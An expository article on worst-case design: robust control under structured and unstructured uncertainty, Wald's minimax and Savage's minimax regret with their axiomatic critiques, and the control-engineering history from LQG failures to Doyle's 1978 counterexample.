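# Structured and unstructured uncertainty, and the conservatism of worst-case design

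## What worst-case design is and when it is too cautious

Worst-case design is a way of choosing a machine, a plan or a decision rule when the designer does not know exactly what conditions it will meet. The designer fixes a set of conditions to guard against, called the uncertainty set, works out each candidate's worst result within that set, and picks the candidate whose worst result is least bad. Control engineers use the method for aircraft and satellites whose mathematical models are never quite right. Decision theorists use it for choices made without known probabilities, and machine-learning researchers use it to train classifiers against deliberately altered inputs. The usual complaint is that the method is too cautious, because it gives up performance to guard against every condition in the set, including conditions that never occur.

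### A feedback loop and the size of its errors

A heated room with a thermostat is a simple control system. The room and its heater are the plant, a term control engineers use for both the physical system being controlled and its mathematical model. The thermostat is the controller, which compares the temperature with the setting and adjusts the heater's valve. The valve affects the temperature and the temperature affects the valve, so the plant and controller form a feedback loop. The loop is stable if limited disturbances, such as an open window, cause only limited swings in temperature. A thermostat that reacts too strongly to delayed readings can make the loop unstable, with each correction overshooting by more than the last.

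Now suppose the valve is imprecise. It delivers k units of heat when commanded to deliver one, where k lies between 0.8 and 1.2. That interval is an uncertainty set, and we can write it as k = 1 + 0.2x, with x between −1 and 1. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese show in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that any interval from k₁ to k₂ can be rewritten the same way, with a centre of (k₁ + k₂)/2 and a relative error of at most (k₂ − k₁)/(k₂ + k₁).

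With several errors at once the designer needs a measure of their joint size, and a norm supplies it. A norm assigns a length to a vector, that is, to a list of numbers. The Lp norm of (x₁, …, xₙ) is (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |xₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p = 2 gives ordinary Euclidean length, and letting p grow without limit gives the L∞ norm, which is simply the largest entry in absolute value. A norm ball is the set of all vectors whose length is at most some radius. In two dimensions the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square. (Lp balls around an image later became the standard description of what an attacker may do to a classifier's input.)

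How much error a loop can tolerate depends on the shape of the set of allowed errors and on whether errors can occur together. Scherer's *Theory of Robust Control* analyses a loop with two imprecise actuators, the devices that carry out the controller's commands. Their relative errors are δ₁ and δ₂, and for one choice of plant the loop is stable exactly when 2 + δ₁ + δ₂ and 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 101δ₁δ₂ are both positive. If only one actuator errs, its strength can rise without limit or fall almost to zero and the loop stays stable. If both err, errors of 10% are enough to destabilise it when one actuator is too strong and the other too weak. The largest safe square centred on zero error has a half-width of about 0.1, and the largest safe disc has a radius of about 0.14. The square suits two actuators that err independently, each within its own tolerance, whereas the disc would suit a limit on their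 combined error.

Some errors depend on how fast the command changes, such as the error of a valve that lags or sticks. Engineers measure the size of such an error with the H∞ norm, the largest factor by which the error can amplify the energy of a signal. To compute it, they find the maximum singular value of the error matrix (the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector) at each frequency and take the highest. The uncertainty is unstructured if the designer assumes only a bound on the error's size, and structured if the designer also knows where the errors enter and what form they take, for example one separate error per actuator.

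### The min-max problem

In general form, let D be the available designs, U the uncertainty set, and L(d, u) the loss that design d suffers in case u. Worst-case design solves

min over d in D of [ max over u in U of L(d, u) ].

In robust control, d is a controller, u a vector of unknown physical parameters, and L usually the norm of the map from disturbances to errors. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) surveys a neighbouring field that took much of its motivation from robust control. That field usually states the problem as minimising an objective subject to constraints that must hold for every u in U. The two forms are interchangeable. The min-max problem becomes a constrained one if we introduce a number t, require L(d, u) ≤ t for every u in U, and minimise t.

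In the example of the heater without its thermometer, the designer must fix one command c for good. The room needs one unit of heat and receives kc, so the loss is |kc − 1|. With k between 0.8 and 1.2, the best command is c = 1 and the worst loss is 0.20. If the designer extends the interval down to 0.5, to allow for a blockage that this valve cannot suffer, the best command rises to about 1.18 and the calculated worst loss to 0.41. The precaution against an impossible case therefore increases the loss for some valves that can occur. A valve at the top of its real range now overheats the room by 41%, and a perfect valve, which would have caused no loss before, overheats it by 18%.

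### When a larger set can stand in for the real one

Designers nevertheless enlarge their sets on purpose, because the true set often has an awkward shape and the mathematics of balls is simple. Scherer calls this covering or "overbounding" the actual uncertainty. In one of his examples, a flexible satellite has a damping coefficient between half and twice its nominal value. He replaces this one-parameter family with a ball of dynamic errors that contains every member of the family and, as he stresses, many more models.

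Replacing the real set U with a larger set V is safe only if V contains every member of U. For any design, the maximum loss over U then cannot exceed the maximum over V, so a guarantee on V is also a guarantee on U. A design that fails somewhere in V may still hold everywhere in U, since the failing case may be one of the additions. If V misses part of U, the inequality may not hold, and the guarantee does not cover the missing part, however large V is.

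According to Dahleh and colleagues, an error bound that covers every possible plant must, at each frequency, be at least as large as the greatest distance between the nominal model and any of those plants. In practice people take shortcuts. The course notes *Uncertainty (in) modelling* take a plant whose gain, time constant and delay each lie between 2 and 3, and set the nominal delay to zero to keep the model simple. According to the notes, the resulting family includes models that were not prescribed. The notes then fit a simple curve as the error bound. The curve does not capture the family perfectly, and the engineer is left to decide whether that is a problem. One description can therefore be too large in some places and too small in others.

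In *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2005), Chen, Aravena and Zhou question the reputation of worst-case methods for safety. They distinguish modelled cases that never occur, which lead to over-design, from real cases that the model omits, which carry a risk of failure. Some omissions are hard to avoid. In a draining tank, the coefficient of the standard linear model grows without limit as the liquid level approaches zero, so any bounded set of coefficients leaves out some levels near zero.

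Their numerical example compares two controllers for a simple plant with two uncertain parameters. Controller A stabilises every plant in a box that covers 91% of the cases that arise, while controller B fails on about 0.02% of the box's area, so a worst-case designer would choose A. But when the parameters follow the assumed bell curves, A fails 2.3% of the time, 112 times as often as B, because it breaks down as soon as one parameter passes 10, not far beyond the edge of the box at 7. They chose the numbers themselves, and a designer with a somewhat larger box would have rejected A, so the example proves that the ranking can reverse but doesn't show how often it does.

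### Two different complaints

Engineers and critics use "conservative" for two faults with different causes. A test is conservative if it can reject a design that works for every case in the true uncertainty set, because the test covers a larger set. A design is pessimistic if it gives up performance to guard against cases that are impossible or very unlikely. This can happen even when the set is exactly right and the test is exact, because a worst-case criterion gives a one-in-a-million case the same weight as a common one.

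An exercise in the lectures of Dahleh and colleagues shows how describing uncertainty with a norm ball can make the test too cautious. A room's deviation x from its target temperature changes at the rate ax + u, where a is an uncertain constant and u is the controller's action. With u = −10x, the deviation changes at the rate (a − 10)x and dies away whenever a is below 10, so every negative value of a is safe. Suppose the test describes the possible values of a by a norm ball centred on zero. To include a = −50, the ball must have a radius of at least 50, so it also includes a = +50, for which the loop is unstable. The test therefore certifies only values between −10 and 10, and rejects a room with a = −50 even though it settles faster than the nominal room with a = 0. Moving the centre of the ball to −100 widens the certified range to between −210 and 10, although the room and the controller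 are unchanged.

The same effect occurs in real control problems, though less obviously. A norm bound discards the phase of an error, which determines whether the error pushes with or against the correction. It also admits systems of any complexity, and Dahleh and colleagues warn that this would "greatly overestimate" the set of possible systems if only a few physical parameters were uncertain. According to the companion notes *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty*, the basic norm test is typically too conservative for systems with several inputs and outputs, because their errors usually have a structure that the test ignores.

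Pessimism in a design is harder to identify, because safety justifies some loss of performance. Dahleh and colleagues design a controller for a beam that they model as rigid, and the simulated response fits on a time axis of 0.35 seconds. The real beam bends, and the loop is unstable when the model includes one bending mode. They then choose a controller that works for a whole set of flexible beams, and its response needs an axis of 300 seconds. Much of that slowness may be necessary, but the example doesn't show how much is due to the bending, because they tried one replacement rather than the best one for the set.

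Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust H2/H∞ control under stochastic requirements*, come closer to measuring how much performance a design loses by guarding against the unlikely cases alone. They studied a flexible spacecraft with 43 uncertain mechanical parameters, nearly all of which reach their limits only at three standard deviations from the mean. They first minimised the effect of sensor noise on the actuators while meeting two other requirements in every possible configuration. Then they relaxed those requirements so that each had to hold only on average over the worst 5% of configurations, and minimised the noise effect averaged the same way. The loop still had to be stable in every configuration. Every measure of the noise effect fell by about 30%, but the stability-margin measure, which has a limit of 1, reached 2.05 in the worst configuration. That configuration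 is very rare; the highest value among 10,000 random samples was 1.58.

*The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) describes a decision maker who hesitates to use a robust solution because it may perform nearly as poorly in other cases as in the worst one. A min-max criterion does not rule out such a solution, because it ranks designs only by their maximum loss.

Caution can also be worthwhile if the model is slightly wrong. Bertsimas and colleagues built portfolios of ten assets from 300 months of returns. One method relied on the exact historical distribution. The other guarded against an uncertainty set in which each return could fall to a lower limit, with a fixed budget for the total falls. The budgeted portfolios looked conservative on the original data. When the returns were randomly altered by up to 1%, those portfolios did about as well as before, while the chance of a loss rose by as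 much as 5–6% for the portfolios based on the exact distribution. Bertsimas and colleagues ran only one random trial, though they call the result typical.

### Three ways to reduce pessimism

One remedy is to describe the uncertainty set more exactly, by deleting the impossible blockage in the heater example and recording that each of the two actuators has its own separate error. In control engineering, this approach led in the 1980s to the structured singular value, μ, a measure of how small an error of the permitted form can destabilise a system. A more exact set corrects an overly conservative test, and designers no longer have to guard against impossible cases. They must still guard against cases that are possible but extremely rare, because those belong in the set.

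Another approach is to keep the set and change the criterion to minimax regret. Decision theorists proposed this criterion some three decades before μ, for different problems. It compares each outcome with the best one available in the same state rather than with zero, so a state in which every option does badly no longer dominates the choice. It needs no probabilities, but it still depends on an extreme, the largest regret over the set.

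The remaining remedy is to assign probabilities to the values in the set and tolerate failures that are rare enough, as Kassarian and colleagues did. This requires information that the other two remedies do not. Their calculation assumes that the distributions of all 43 parameters are perfectly known. Intermediate methods assume less. *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (2025) divides the set into several parts, estimates a probability for each, and guards against errors in those estimates. Dividing the set into more parts makes the solution less conservative. Allowing for larger errors makes it more conservative, and if the allowance is large enough, all the probability can fall on the part that contains the worst case, which makes the problem ordinary worst-case design again.

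With each remedy, the designer still has to choose how much protection to build in. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) lists the lack of a systematic way to select the family or size of the set as a common misgiving about worst-case models. It proposes varying the size, plotting performance against robustness, and choosing a point on the resulting curve. Designers can then see how much performance they would give up for more robustness before they commit. The curve still depends on the family of sets, and the paper notes that different families can give contradictory recommendations.

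## 1945–1954: Wald's minimax rule and Savage's minimax regret

Minimax regret comes from mathematical statistics, mostly from the work of Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage. Wald, a geometer trained in Vienna, lost his post after the Nazi takeover of Austria in 1938 and emigrated to the United States, where he turned to statistics. Savage was a younger colleague in a wartime research group at Columbia University. Both wanted to know how someone should act on data when the probabilities of the possible states of the world are unknown. Savage's eventual rule differs from Wald's by one subtraction.

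### Wald's game against Nature

Wald treated a statistical test or estimate as an action with consequences, whereas most statisticians of the 1930s thought of it as an assertion. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces this idea from a 1939 paper to Wald's 1950 book and divides the resulting decision problem into four parts: a set of possible actions; a set of possible states of the world, one of which is the true one; a weight function that gives the loss from each action in each state; and an experiment that supplies data that depend on the true state. Before the experiment, the statistician chooses a decision function δ, which assigns an action to every possible result. The risk r(F, δ) is the average loss from using δ when the true state is F, plus the average cost of the experiment.

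That cost mattered in practice. In 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained that statisticians' tests of naval shells went on long after an experienced officer could have seen which method of firing was better. Wald responded with a test of no fixed length in which, after each result, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or fires another round. He again considered the worst case, writing in 1945 that if nobody knew how often the hypothesis was true in the long run, it was "perhaps more reasonable" to minimise the largest expected number of rounds.

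A statistician who knew the probability of every state could average the risk over the states and choose the decision function with the lowest average, which Wald called a Bayes solution. Wald thought that these prior probabilities often did not exist or were unknown. For those cases he offered the minimax solution, the decision function whose largest risk over all the states is smallest. This is worst-case design, with decision functions as the designs and states of the world as the uncertainty set.

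In 1928 John von Neumann analysed games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Wald pointed out in 1945 that his decision problem had the same mathematical form, with the statistician choosing δ and Nature choosing F. He acknowledged that Nature has no interest in the statistician's losses, but wrote in 1950 that, because Nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted to make the risk as large as possible. In the same book he called minimax "a reasonable solution" for problems with no known prior. Giocoli describes this defence as timid, and Wald seems to have valued the rule mainly for its use in proofs. He showed, for instance, that under fairly general conditions a minimax solution is also a Bayes solution for some prior. Someone who follows the rule therefore often acts exactly like someone who holds the beliefs about the states that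 make the problem hardest.

### Savage's subtraction

The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* asked Savage for a review of the 1950 book that would also explain the theory informally. It appeared in 1951, after Wald had died in a plane crash. Savage wrote I(a, s) for the income from act a in state s, and defined

L(a, s) = max over a′ of I(a′, s) − I(a, s).

L is the amount by which act a falls short of the best act available in that state. The rule is to choose the act whose largest L over all states is smallest. Savage called L the loss, but most later writers call it regret and call the rule minimax regret.

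Take two acts, a and b, and two states:

| Act | Income in s₁ | Income in s₂ | Regret in s₁ | Regret in s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99 |

When the outcomes are incomes, the minimax rule becomes "maximin": choose the act whose lowest income is highest. That act is b, which never pays less than 1. But b earns one unit more than a in s₁ and 99 fewer in s₂. The largest regret is 1 for a and 99 for b, so minimax regret selects a. (Wald and Savage also let the person choose between acts at random. Taking a with probability 0.99 would lower the largest expected regret a little further, to 0.99. The examples below leave randomisation out unless they mention it.)

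The general minimax regret rule is Savage's, although his review presented the subtraction as part of Wald's own principle. Savage (1972) corrects this in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He reports that Wald had always stated his rule in terms of negative income, and told Savage in conversation that the version with the subtraction was Savage's own. Savage still claimed little originality, because in the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best act in each state has an income of exactly zero, so L(a, s) = −I(a, s) and the two rules coincide. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, discusses weight functions of this kind, which assign 0 to a correct decision and 1 to a wrong one.

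Similar ideas appeared in the 1940s. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, describes the "most stringent" tests in Wald's 1943 work, which apply minimax regret to the power of a test. Power is the test's chance of detecting that a hypothesis is false. For each state, the statistician finds the highest power that any test with the same false-alarm rate can reach, and then chooses the test whose largest shortfall from that maximum is smallest. The Swiss economist Jürg Niehans also arrived at a regret rule independently in 1948. Savage disliked the word "regret" because it was "charged with emotion" and because it suggested that the person always finds out afterwards which choice would have been better.

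### Why maximin can make evidence worthless

Savage had a strong reason for insisting on the subtraction. In his example, a person about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. Replacing the ladder has a utility of −1 in either case. Using it has a utility of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective and causes an injury. Maximin recommends replacing the ladder, which is reasonable here.

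Suppose, though, that a free inspection gives the right answer nine times in ten. If the person follows the inspector's advice and the ladder is defective, the expected income is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9. Replacing the ladder without an inspection guarantees −1. Under maximin, the person should therefore replace the ladder whatever the inspector finds, and even a perfect inspection would only produce a tie. Savage called the rule based on raw income "utterly untenable" for statistics. Minimax regret more sensibly favors following the inspector over always replacing the ladder. Using a defective ladder has a regret of 9 and replacing a sound one has a regret of 2, so always replacing the ladder has a largest regret of 2. Following the inspector has an expected regret of 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound.

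An example by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, which Savage also discusses, shows where the trouble comes from. A person watches n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, p, is unknown, and then names a number q as a forecast for the next toss. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. The expected penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term comes from the coin's randomness, and even someone who knew p could not avoid it. It is largest for a fair coin, where it equals 1/4. A forecaster who minimises the largest expected penalty therefore answers q = 1/2 every time, even after a thousand heads. Regret removes p(1 − p) and leaves (q − p)². The minimax-regret forecast does use the tosses, and its expected regret is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) whatever p is. After 100 tosses that is about 0.002, whereas a forecaster who always answers 1/2 can have a regret as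 high as 0.25.

The econometrician Charles Manski later argued for using minimax regret to choose medical treatments, where the same thing happens. Suppose the standard treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures an unknown share p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Keeping the standard treatment guarantees a cure rate of 0.5. Any plan that adopts the new treatment after some trial result has an expected cure rate below 0.5 for some p, because a poor treatment can do well in a trial by luck. Maximin therefore never adopts the new treatment, however large the trial or good the results.

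In a trial with a single patient, one plan is to adopt the new treatment if that patient recovers. If p is above 0.5, the plan wrongly rejects the treatment with probability 1 − p and loses p − 0.5 in cures, so the expected regret is (p − 0.5)(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.75, where it is 0.0625. If p is below 0.5, the expected regret is p(0.5 − p), which also peaks at 0.0625. No plan based on one patient has a smaller maximum regret, and never adopting the treatment has a maximum regret of 0.5. The minimax regret rule therefore uses the evidence, but few doctors would change a treatment after one recovery. Regret counts a missed cure and a lost cure equally, and it takes no account of any prior experience that most new treatments fail.

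### A compromise among people who disagree

Removing unavoidable losses doesn't explain why anyone should minimise the largest remaining loss. The question was awkward for Savage because he had come to believe that a person's degrees of belief can serve as probabilities, and someone with probabilities can usually maximise expected income instead. According to Giocoli, Savage saw a use for minimax in his 1951 review when a group has to decide, since there may be no reason to put one member's beliefs ahead of another's. Each member works out how far each proposed act falls short of the one they think best. The group then picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest, so that, in Savage's words, "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible".

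Savage illustrates this with Peter and Paul, who must place one joint bet on whether the majority of a large electorate voted for or against a measure. Peter is certain that 55% voted for it, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. Before betting, they may look at 1,001 ballots drawn at random. If they agree to bet with the majority in the sample, each puts the probability of losing at about 0.0008, the chance that the sample has the wrong majority. Without the sample, their best option would be to toss a coin, with a largest loss of 0.5.

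The argument is ingenious, and Savage openly acknowledged its weaknesses. The rule doesn't depend on how many people hold an opinion, so one eccentric counts as much as everyone else together. Members can gain by misreporting their beliefs. Once Peter and Paul have seen the ballots, one of them will probably want to back out, because the sample hasn't changed his mind about the electorate.

Savage also suggests that a single person could use the rule when their beliefs are too vague to rely on. If the largest possible regret is small, that person can defend the choice to a sceptical adviser by pointing out that it cannot be much worse than the best available act, while the adviser's preferred act might turn out far worse. This argument works best when observations are cheap, since collecting data is usually what makes the largest regret small. It does not support the rule in problems where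 even the minimax act may have a large regret.

### Options that nobody chooses

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised what became the main objection to minimax regret. Adding an option can change which of the old options the rule selects, even if the new option is not selected itself. Suppose that a pays 0 in s₁ and 10 in s₂, and b pays 5 and 6. The best incomes are 5 and 10, so the largest regret is 5 for a and 4 for b, and the rule selects b. Now add c, which pays −10 and 18:

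| Act | Income in s₁, s₂ | Largest regret without c | Largest regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 10 | 5 | 8 |
| b | 5, 6 | 4 | 12 |
| c | −10, 18 | – | 15 |

Adding c raises the best income in s₂ from 10 to 18. This adds 8 to the regret of both a and b in s₂, where b already had the greater regret, so the minimax regret rule now selects a, even though c is not chosen and the incomes from a and b have not changed. Maximin avoids this problem because an act's lowest income does not depend on which other acts are available.

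Savage agreed that this would be absurd if the rule were meant to find the best act, and compared it to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. But he knew nobody who said the rule could do that. Ranking acts consistently, while also respecting some basic principles of preference, amounts to having personal probabilities, and people turn to minimax regret when they can't supply those. He also thought the reversal was natural for a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after learning that goose was available, because the new option changes what some members would be giving up.

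The reply is reasonable for committees but less comforting for a designer working alone. Whoever lists the options can influence the result by adding one that nobody would choose. A designer who uses regret therefore has to justify the list of options as well as the uncertainty set.

### Milnor's comparison of four rules

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules of this kind by means of axioms, simple conditions that a good rule might be expected to meet. The mathematician John Milnor included two rules besides those of Wald and Savage. The Laplace rule treats all the states as equally probable and chooses the option with the highest average. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. It scores each option as

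α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome),

where the person chooses α between 0 and 1. In the first table above, a scores 100α and b scores 1, so any α over 0.01 is enough to select a.

All four rules rank the available options completely and without cycles, and ignore the labels on options and states. They prefer an option that is better in every state, and a change in the unit or zero point of the payoff scale doesn't affect them. They also satisfy a continuity condition, which concerns sequences of slightly different problems. They differ on four further conditions:

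| Condition | Wald (maximin) | Hurwicz | Savage (regret) | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not change how the others rank | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing the same state twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding a constant to every payoff in one state changes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fifty-fifty mixture of two equally ranked options is at least as good as either | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

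The failure on the first condition is Chernoff's objection. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives a simple case where the Laplace rule fails on duplicated states. One option pays 8 and 2 in two states, and another pays 1 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4, so the first option ranks higher. If we split the second state into two states with the same payoffs, the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option ranks higher. Anyone using the Laplace rule must therefore decide what counts as one state, and there may be no good way to do so.

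TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls the condition about constants "bonus invariance". If every option gets the same bonus in some state, the bonus shouldn't affect the choice. Maximin violates this. If every option in the first table gets an extra 200 in s₁, a gives 200 and 100, b gives 201 and 1, and maximin switches from b to a. The regrets don't change. Hurwicz's rule also fails on mixtures for any α above zero. With three states, options giving (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) both score 10α, but their 50–50 mixture gives (0, 5, 5) on average and scores only 5α.

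Gustafsson shows that no rule can satisfy a set of conditions slightly stronger than these tests. By symmetry, options paying (2, 1) and (1, 2) rank equally. If the second state is split in two, (2, 1, 1) ranks equally with (1, 2, 2), which by symmetry ranks equally with (2, 2, 1). If adding options doesn't change these rankings, (2, 2, 1) must rank equally with (2, 1, 1). But (2, 2, 1) is better in the middle state and no worse in the others, so it should rank higher.

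*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* uses nearly the same steps to explain a result Hurwicz obtained in 1951. If a rule treats states symmetrically, ignores duplicated states and never ranks an option below another that it equals or beats in every state, then it must rank any two options with the same best and worst outcomes equally, whatever their intermediate outcomes.

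So dependence on unchosen options is one of several defects, and a person has to choose which to accept. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret can all rank two options equally when one is better in some states and worse in none. Savage therefore added a second step to minimax regret that discards any option beaten in this way.

### What the later axioms support

Stoye (2011) derives the common criteria of statistical decision theory from one framework and finds that a single axiom, the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, separates maximin from minimax regret. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person faces the original choice between a (0, 100) and b (1, 1) or receives 200 in s₁ and nothing in s₂. The second possibility is the same whatever the person chooses, so according to the axiom it should make no difference to the choice. The average payoffs become (100, 50)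 for a and (100.5, 0.5) for b, and maximin switches from b to a. The regrets are halved, and minimax regret selects a both times.

Anyone who finds independence compelling has a reason to prefer regret. But someone who wants to avoid disaster may reject independence, because a gain in the worst state makes that state less of a disaster. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) defend maximin along these lines in *Characterizing cautious choice*. They accept that, with infinitely many states, maximin can select an act that another act beats in every state. In their view, cautious choice is about avoiding terrible outcomes, and two acts can be equally good at that even if one is better in every state.

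Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, found a gap that affects both rules. Milnor's proofs assume that the same payoffs are possible in every state, which is often false. For example, a firm may earn less in any recession than in any boom. Suppose that the only possible payoffs are 0 or 1 in s₁ and 10, 20 or 25 in s₂, and that one act pays (0, 20) and another pays (1, 10). Maximin depends only on the payoffs in s₁ and selects the second act. A rule that depends only on the payoffs in s₂ would select the first, and it also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. The symmetry axiom normally prevents this by allowing payoffs to be swapped between states, but here no payoff can occur in both.

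Regret compares payoffs only within a state, and it responds to both states in this example, where the largest regrets are 1 and 10. But Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms for minimax regret also fail to single it out when the payoff ranges don't overlap. When the ranges do overlap and independence is one of the axioms, minimax regret is again the only rule that satisfies them. The axiomatic case for either rule thus depends on being able to compare payoffs across states.

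### When regret is pessimistic too

Minimax regret helps only if some states are worse than others for every act. If the best available payoff is the same in every state, minimax regret and maximin select the same act, because subtracting the same amount from every payoff does not change how the acts rank. This limits the usefulness of minimax regret in its later applications to controller design and the training of neural networks.

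Like other worst-case rules, minimax regret ignores how likely each state is. Suppose protection against a freak accident costs 10, and the accident costs 30 without protection and nothing extra with it. Buying protection has a regret of 10 if the accident doesn't happen, and going without has a regret of 20 if it does. The rule therefore recommends protection even if the chance of an accident is one in a million. Savage gives a milder example from the 1950s, an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. If randomisation is allowed, minimax regret recommends tossing a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, which almost anyone at the time would have refused.

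A statistical example from Hodges and Lehmann shows the same fault in a less artificial setting. Someone observes x successes in n trials and estimates the probability of success, p, with a penalty equal to the squared error. A perfect estimate has no penalty, so the penalty is already a regret. The usual estimate, x/n, has an expected penalty of p(1 − p)/n. The minimax estimate moves x/n slightly towards 1/2, which makes the expected penalty 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every p. With 100,000 trials, the minimax estimate does very slightly better near p = 0.5, where estimation is hardest, and worse everywhere else. Its expected penalty is lower only if p is between about 0.46 and 0.54, and even at p = 0.5 it is only about 0.6% lower. At p = 0.8 it is about 55% higher.

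Savage accepted this objection and concluded that the rule was at best a rule of thumb. His opinion of it fell further as he became a committed Bayesian. In 1961, as quoted by Giocoli, he called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure", and in the preface to the 1972 edition of his book he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the older statistics.

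## 1975–1981: control engineers adopt norm-bounded uncertainty

Through the 1960s and early 1970s, control theorists mostly optimised a controller for a single model of the plant and assumed that the model was accurate. Around 1975, some of these controllers did badly in realistic studies. Within about six years, many theorists had replaced the single model with a set of plants, usually a norm ball around the original one, and were designing for the worst case in that set. They could now calculate how much model error a loop would tolerate, though the ball often allowed for many errors that could never occur in the real plant.

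### Optimal controllers and inaccurate models

The standard method was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer models the plant as a linear system and describes the disturbances and sensor noise as random signals with known statistics. The LQG controller minimises the average of a cost that adds squared deviations from the target to squared control effort. Its Kalman filter estimates the plant's state (the variables that determine its future behaviour) by running a copy of the model and correcting it with each measurement. The controller's regulator then multiplies the estimated state by fixed gains to produce the command.

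Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe an early disappointment in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. They blame neglect of stability margins, meaning the amount of error a loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. Their diagnosis is hard to check because the study was classified and they rely on comments by Michael Athans of MIT, who had been a consultant on it.

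The F-8C study is better documented. NASA used this jet to test computerised flight control, and its dynamics changed too much between flight conditions for one fixed controller to work. The guidelines also ruled out sensors for airspeed and altitude. A team under Athans designed one LQG controller for each flight condition and blended their commands, weighting each by the estimated probability that its model was correct. In a 1975 conference paper, *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft*, Athans, Greene and colleagues warned that a controller designed for one condition could make the aircraft unstable in another. They also noted that the aircraft "never coincides with the mathematical models". Even their two sets of figures for it, one from wind-tunnel tests and one from linearised equations, disagreed.

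They still rated the simulated performance as very good, and it hardly changed when they removed the true flight condition from the set of models. The team's later paper was less positive, and its conclusion, quoted by Safonov and Fan, mentions "certain theoretical weaknesses" and the need for "common sense pragmatic techniques". In *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124*, Athans (1984) recalls that the algorithm did "several strange things that we could not explain", and that two doctoral theses failed to explain them either. Of the many parallel designs for the aircraft, only Honeywell's, which NASA's grant monitor had labelled the most "conservative", eventually flew.

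This is mixed evidence against LQG, because the blending scheme could go wrong even if every individual controller was sound. In one simulation, the scheme found the correct model in under a second and then drifted to a wrong one, because the aircraft had settled and the measurements no longer distinguished the models.

### Doyle's counterexample

By 1978, theorists knew that the regulator was robust if it received the exact state. According to Safonov and Fan, Athans's student P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that every actuator's gain could fall by half or rise without limit, all at the same time, without destabilising the loop. Safonov and Athans then showed that the regulator also tolerated phase shifts of up to 60 degrees in every channel. Nobody had settled whether any such guarantee survived when a Kalman filter had to estimate the state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978),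 a two-page note whose full abstract is "There are none", showed that no such guarantee did.

John Doyle's plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, which change at the rates

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w and dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w.

Here u is the command and w is a random disturbance of intensity σ. The sensor measures x₁ with noise of intensity 1. The controller minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal regulator multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects each estimate by d times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

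Now suppose the actuator delivers m times the command. The filter still assumes m = 1, so it mispredicts the effect of every command, and the regulator reacts to the resulting errors in the estimates. The loop can be stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. (The roots of this polynomial determine whether deviations grow or die away.) Only the last two coefficients depend on m:

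d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df.

The second coefficient is positive only if m is below 1 + 1/(df). When q and σ are both 1, d and f are each about 4.24, so a gain increase of 5.6% destabilises the loop. When q and σ are both 1,000, an increase of 0.09% destabilises it. The first coefficient limits decreases in gain in a similar way. We can make the margin as small as we like in both directions by making q and σ large enough.

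Engineers often increased q and σ in the hope of making a loop less sensitive. A larger q reduces the relative penalty on control effort, and a larger σ makes the filter rely more on its measurements. Doyle added that margins could also vanish for stable plants, so this plant's instability was not the cause.

The counterexample rules out a margin that holds for all LQG controllers, but it doesn't show that every one is fragile. Doyle concluded that designers had to check each design separately, as their classical predecessors had done. He was later harsher about the guarantees for regulators with exact state measurements. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) says they were "of no practical value" and calls the whole idea of guaranteed margins "a bit silly".

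### From a single gain to a ball of matrices

Checking one gain at a time is inadequate for a plant with several actuators and sensors, as Scherer's two-actuator loop shows. Engineers could instead give each uncertain parameter a range and check the combinations, but Lehtomaki (1981) points out in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, an MIT thesis supervised by Athans, that parameter ranges don't cover dynamics missing from the model.

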